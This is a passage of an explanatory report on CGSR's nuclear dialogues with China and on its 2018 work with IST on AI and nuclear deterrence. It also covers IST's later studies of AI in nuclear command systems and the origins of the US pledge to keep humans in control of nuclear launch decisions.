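In March 2024, Pacific Forum's Santoro revived the earlier dialogue as track 2 talks in Shanghai. Taipei Times (2024) described the talks as part of the dialogue that stalled when the Trump administration withdrew funding. According to The Japan Times (2024), Chinese delegates said they would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan because they were sure they could win there with conventional forces. US allies are also interested in the talks. Santoro discussed them in January 2026 at a roundtable with a disarmament center in Japan (JIIA, *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues*, 2026).

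The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, holds yearly talks in Beijing with the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, and a network of Asia-Pacific leaders. The talks cover "fail-safe" measures, which prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) includes a plan to raise the talks to track 1.5. At the third round, on November 9 and 10, 2026, participants compared views on the risks AI could create around nuclear weapons. NTI lists nobody from CGSR in the US delegation to that round.

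Grandview also works with Inter Mediate, a British mediation group, on a dialogue about strategic stability. CUSEF (2025), a Hong Kong foundation that supports the dialogue, named Rose Gottemoeller and a former STRATCOM commander among the Americans at the December 2025 meeting. It identified Gottemoeller by her former government and NATO posts, not her CGSR fellowship. One of the Chinese experts, Sun Xiangli of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, had taken part in CGSR's 2020 review. The same specialists often meet under different hosts, so contacts made in one series of talks can continue after it ends.

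The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard University and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held another track 2 meeting in July 2025. Peach reports that the American delegation briefed the State Department when it returned. The Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department also run a track 1.5 dialogue, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes an agenda of trade, health, AI and general relations, not nuclear weapons.

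Official contacts have also picked up. In October 2026, the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). On November 19, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they announced no specific steps, and that US and Chinese officials had last held an arms control meeting in November 2023. If the new dialogue goes ahead, it could become the sustained official conversation that the Beijing and Hawaii talks failed to produce. It came out of a summit in Shenzhen, and no public evidence links it to those talks or to CGSR.

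## What has CGSR done on AI and other new technologies, and with whom?

CGSR's best-documented work on artificial intelligence is a pair of meetings it held in 2018 with Technology for Global Security, a small San Francisco Bay Area nonprofit now called the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST later studied AI in nuclear command systems with other partners, while CGSR continued to publish and hold workshops on new technologies. There is no public evidence that either organization brought about the US commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, though IST was better placed to influence it.

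### The 2018 partnership

The Institute for Security and Technology's series of events began before CGSR joined. According to its *AI and International Security*, the law firm Cooley hosted the first event in February 2017, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hosted the second that May. CGSR joined for a roundtable on June 29, 2018. Technology for Global Security's *Roundtable Discussion* (2018) lists academics, research scientists, venture capitalists, civil society and industry among those present, but no officials or military officers.

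Policymakers did attend the larger workshop on September 20 and 21. *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, the reading list Loss (2018) compiled for CGSR, framed the question as whether the United States would have to rethink nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade.

The summaries of the two meetings name neither the participants nor an outside funder. According to the September summary, the work was done under the laboratory's contract with the Department of Energy, so Livermore presumably paid for CGSR's share. It is unclear who paid for IST's share. IST has named the funders of its later nuclear projects, so it may not have had a grant for this one.

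In June, participants agreed that AI was not "ready for primetime" in war. A system that did one task well could fail if the task changed slightly, and war zones change constantly. Training also required enormous numbers of examples that people had labeled with the right answer. Much of what senior commanders think about, such as another government's intentions, can't be turned into such examples.

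Participants also worried about the "black box" problem, in which users can't see how a system reached its answer. A commander who gets an enemy's location from such a system has no good way to check it, and investigators will struggle to work out what went wrong. As attacks become faster, people may no longer be involved in many decisions. A government that doubts it could defend itself in time would then have a reason to attack first.

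The partners released a white paper, Technology for Global Security's *AI and Human Decision-Making*, on November 28, 2018, the same day as the roundtable summary. It makes much the same case a little more cautiously: the technologies "may not" be ready, and speed "could" favor striking first. It recommends regular contact between AI researchers and policymakers and offers questions for them to discuss, including how to plan for artificial general intelligence, but it does not propose a rule that a government could adopt.

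The argument that AI is confined to narrow tasks no longer holds, because a single AI model can now do many unrelated jobs. The worry about systems whose reasoning users can't check has held up better.

The September workshop dealt more directly with nuclear weapons. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) describes how AI could make a nuclear standoff less stable. Better analysis of satellite and drone data might let a country find its enemy's missiles and destroy them with accurate non-nuclear weapons. Missile defenses, also improved by AI, might then stop the few that survived. A country that feared such an attack would want to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert or move them around, and it might launch them in response to a false warning.

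Participants thought no one was yet close to being able to carry out a successful disarming strike. But the danger arises even if an enemy only believes that one is possible. Some said an AI arms race had already begun, while others thought the consequences for security had been exaggerated. Participants also doubted that traditional arms control could help, because most AI has civilian uses too and limits would be nearly impossible to verify.

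The group thought it "highly unlikely" that leaders, democratic or autocratic, would knowingly let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because they would want to keep that power themselves. Gasser and colleagues said that whether automated systems would always do what people wanted was beyond the scope of the workshop. That left out an important part of the problem, because a president can keep sole authority to launch and still rely on a warning or a recommendation from a system that nobody in the room understands.

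### Zachary Davis on AI in war

The partners' joint report came out on February 13, 2019. Its questions and arguments came from the June and September meetings, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Military*. In March CGSR published its own paper by Zachary Davis, a senior fellow at the center who also taught at the Naval Postgraduate School. That October Davis published another version in *PRISM*, a National Defense University journal with a military readership. The three publications open in nearly the same words and ask many of the same questions, so they are better counted as one piece of work than as three independent studies.

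Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, argues that AI is an "enabling" technology. It makes existing weapons, sensors and planning tools work better, as electricity improved factories, but it is not a decisive new weapon in itself. He expects four main effects on deterrence:

- Countries may come to fear a surprise attack more, for the reasons the September workshop discussed.
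- The effect on Asia and Europe will be mixed. At first, AI should help the United States and its allies get past the missiles and air defenses that Russia and China use to keep them at a distance.
- Competition could be stabilizing if rivals keep up with one another and nobody gains a lasting advantage.
- Bad data, sabotage or unexpected interactions between systems could cause mistakes that nobody intended.

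The first two effects are hard to separate. Davis thinks AI would be good at finding mobile missile batteries, which would be useful in a conventional war over Taiwan or the Baltic states. But China or Russia could not be sure that the same sensors weren't also looking for its nuclear missiles. Davis also warns, at the end of the paper, that a country losing a conventional war to better technology might turn to nuclear weapons. If so, the US advantage he welcomes could make a war less likely but more dangerous if it started.

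Davis's best argument, about speed, draws on the Cuban missile crisis. On October 19, 1962, early in the crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Diplomacy settled the crisis about ten days later. Davis suggests that a system built to recommend the fastest effective strike might have recommended the same as LeMay, because battlefield AI would not account for what diplomats were doing.

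Davis also argues that the difficulty with keeping a human "in the loop" will be coordinating the many people involved. A modern battle involves several military services, intelligence agencies, contractors and allies, each with its own systems and chain of command. He is nevertheless confident that governments won't leave decisions of war and peace to predictive software, and he thinks some uses of AI in nuclear command and control would strengthen deterrence. The paper gave officials a list of dangers to watch for, but it concluded that AI would not undermine the US deterrence posture in the near term, so it gave them little reason to change nuclear policy.

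### Strategic latency and other technologies

Davis's work on AI grew out of an older CGSR project on "strategic latency", the military potential of technologies that may have been developed for other purposes. A cheap drone or a commercial image-recognition program has this potential even if no army has used it yet. The idea matters to governments because it is harder to estimate what a rival could do with technology that anyone can buy than to count its missiles.

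In 2014, CGSR published *Strategic Latency and World Power*, edited by Davis, Ronald Lehman and Michael Nacht. Davis and Nacht followed it in 2018 with *Strategic Latency: Red, White, and Blue*, on how to manage the security consequences of disruptive technologies. It has chapters on the role of the national laboratories and on partnerships between government and business.

The project was meant for a military audience and may have had a military sponsor. According to his biography in the 2019 paper, Davis was leading work on advanced technologies with a focus on special operations forces, but the biography does not name the funder. A third volume, *Strategic Latency Unleashed* (2021), covered what new technology meant for those forces. Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, co-edited it, so people from the two organizations kept working together after 2018, though not on nuclear command.

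The center has also held workshops on new technology without IST as a co-host. Its first workshop devoted to cybersecurity and internet governance was in February 2018, according to its *Cyberspace, Information Strategy and International Security (Workshop Summary)*. The center returned to AI at a workshop on January 17 and 18, 2024, with more than 50 people from the United States and allied countries. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agenda covered economic competitiveness as well as military uses. Generative AI had by then become a major commercial product, and the center brought developers and security specialists together, as it had in 2018.

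### IST's later work on nuclear command

IST moved on to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Its partners and funders changed at the same time.

| IST's work | Partners | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Two meetings on military AI, 2018 | CGSR | Not named |
| Workshop on NC3, January 2019 | Nautilus Institute and Stanford's Preventive Defense Project | MacArthur Foundation |
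| Study of AI in NC3, published February 2023 | Help from Sandia National Laboratories | State Department |
| Project on AI in NC3, since 2025 | Working groups of outside experts | Longview Philanthropy |

The 2019 workshop brought 50 specialists to Stanford. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants thought AI and other new technologies could make command systems more reliable in some ways and more vulnerable in others. They wanted nuclear powers to share what they had learned from past failures. They also called for urgent attention to the practice of letting one person order a nuclear strike with little or no consultation. This adds usefully to the debate about AI, because the safety of keeping a human in control depends on that person and the procedures around them.

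For the 2023 study, IST ran an exercise in which officials and AI researchers advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. AI took on a larger role as the game went on, first combining data, then supporting decisions and finally helping to choose targets. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, found that players trusted advice from humans more than from machines. Few objected to a tool for limiting casualties, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial. Some players wanted to keep the AI running during the crisis to check its accuracy, without acting on its recommendations.

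The exercise is better evidence of what worried these players than of how real leaders would behave. AI has improved a great deal since then, and officials who now use it every day may trust it more. The opposite problem, accepting AI's answers too readily, could therefore be more serious than it looked in the game.

The study proposed confidence-building measures, steps rivals can take to reduce mistrust without a full treaty. Governments could promise not to use AI in certain weapons, agree on safety standards, train their officials or improve crisis hotlines. Such promises avoid some of the difficulty participants had raised in 2018, because they don't rely on inspectors to count or examine software. For the same reason, a government could break one without anybody noticing.

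The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began its current project with a workshop in Washington on April 10, 2025. More than 60 people attended, according to IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). One conclusion was that no credible framework existed for certifying AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). That December, IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced four working groups, covering competition, foreign perspectives, technical trends and governance. They are meant to produce recommendations for the Pentagon, STRATCOM, the National Security Council, other nuclear-armed governments and AI companies.

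CGSR does not appear to have been formally involved in any of these later stages. It was not a convener in 2019, and the 2023 study's acknowledgments list Sandia but not Livermore. The announcement of the current project doesn't mention CGSR, and the experts listed in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), are IST's own. *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024), the institute's history of its AI work, lists the 2018 partnership separately and traces the NC3 work to the Stanford workshop.

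At least one person, Andrew Reddie, helped write both the summary of the September 2018 workshop and the 2023 study, so he could have carried ideas from one to the other. CGSR analysts may also have attended some of IST's meetings, whose rules kept participants' names private.

### Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

The US commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons is a good test of CGSR's influence because it is specific and public. In the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. That December, Congress included a policy statement in the annual defense act that AI should not compromise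 the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

The 2022 promise extends to the information a president receives, but the statement with China covers only the decision itself. A country could let AI interpret all its warning data and still comply with the statement.

The American law is the firmest of the three as of late 2026, because Biden has left office and only Congress can repeal a statute. The new three-way dialogue on nuclear risks has not yet strengthened the 2024 statement.

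None of the three texts cites CGSR or IST. That is weak evidence against influence, because posture reviews, summit statements and laws seldom cite outside research. The content and timing of the two organizations' work are better evidence of whether they had influence.

Little in CGSR's work connects it with the commitment. Participants in the 2018 workshop expected leaders to keep control of nuclear weapons anyway, and neither their summary nor Davis's paper recommended a public US pledge. Participants did warn against taking humans out of the loop to gain speed, but they were discussing battlefield AI.

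The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a better claim to have influenced policy, at least the agreement with China. Its 2023 study came out four months after the posture review, too late for the published version to have influenced it, although Pentagon officials took part in the research. The study did recommend promises of this general kind, and the State Department's arms control bureau had paid for it. IST hosted the head of that bureau, Mallory Stewart, at a meeting on responsible AI on October 25, 2023, less than two weeks before she led the US side in arms control talks with China. But there is no public account of her using IST's proposals.

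A more likely source is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. In March 2021 it recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from China and Russia. The Biden administration later did much the same. The commission also described human control as existing US policy, so after 2021 the main change was how openly Washington stated it.

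### The laboratory's credit for work on AI risk

In its 2025 evaluation, NNSA praised Livermore's work on AI risk as part of nuclear counterterrorism, which involves stopping terrorists from getting nuclear weapons and preparing for what would happen if they did. The risk was therefore probably that AI could help someone build or acquire a weapon, rather than that it could affect deterrence between governments, so the praise was probably not for CGSR's workshops.

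Livermore also has many people working on AI outside the center. Davis's paper mentions a laboratory project that used neural networks to search images, text and video for signs that a country was trying to develop nuclear weapons. NNSA was more likely praising technical teams like that one than a policy center, though the evaluation does not identify the experts.
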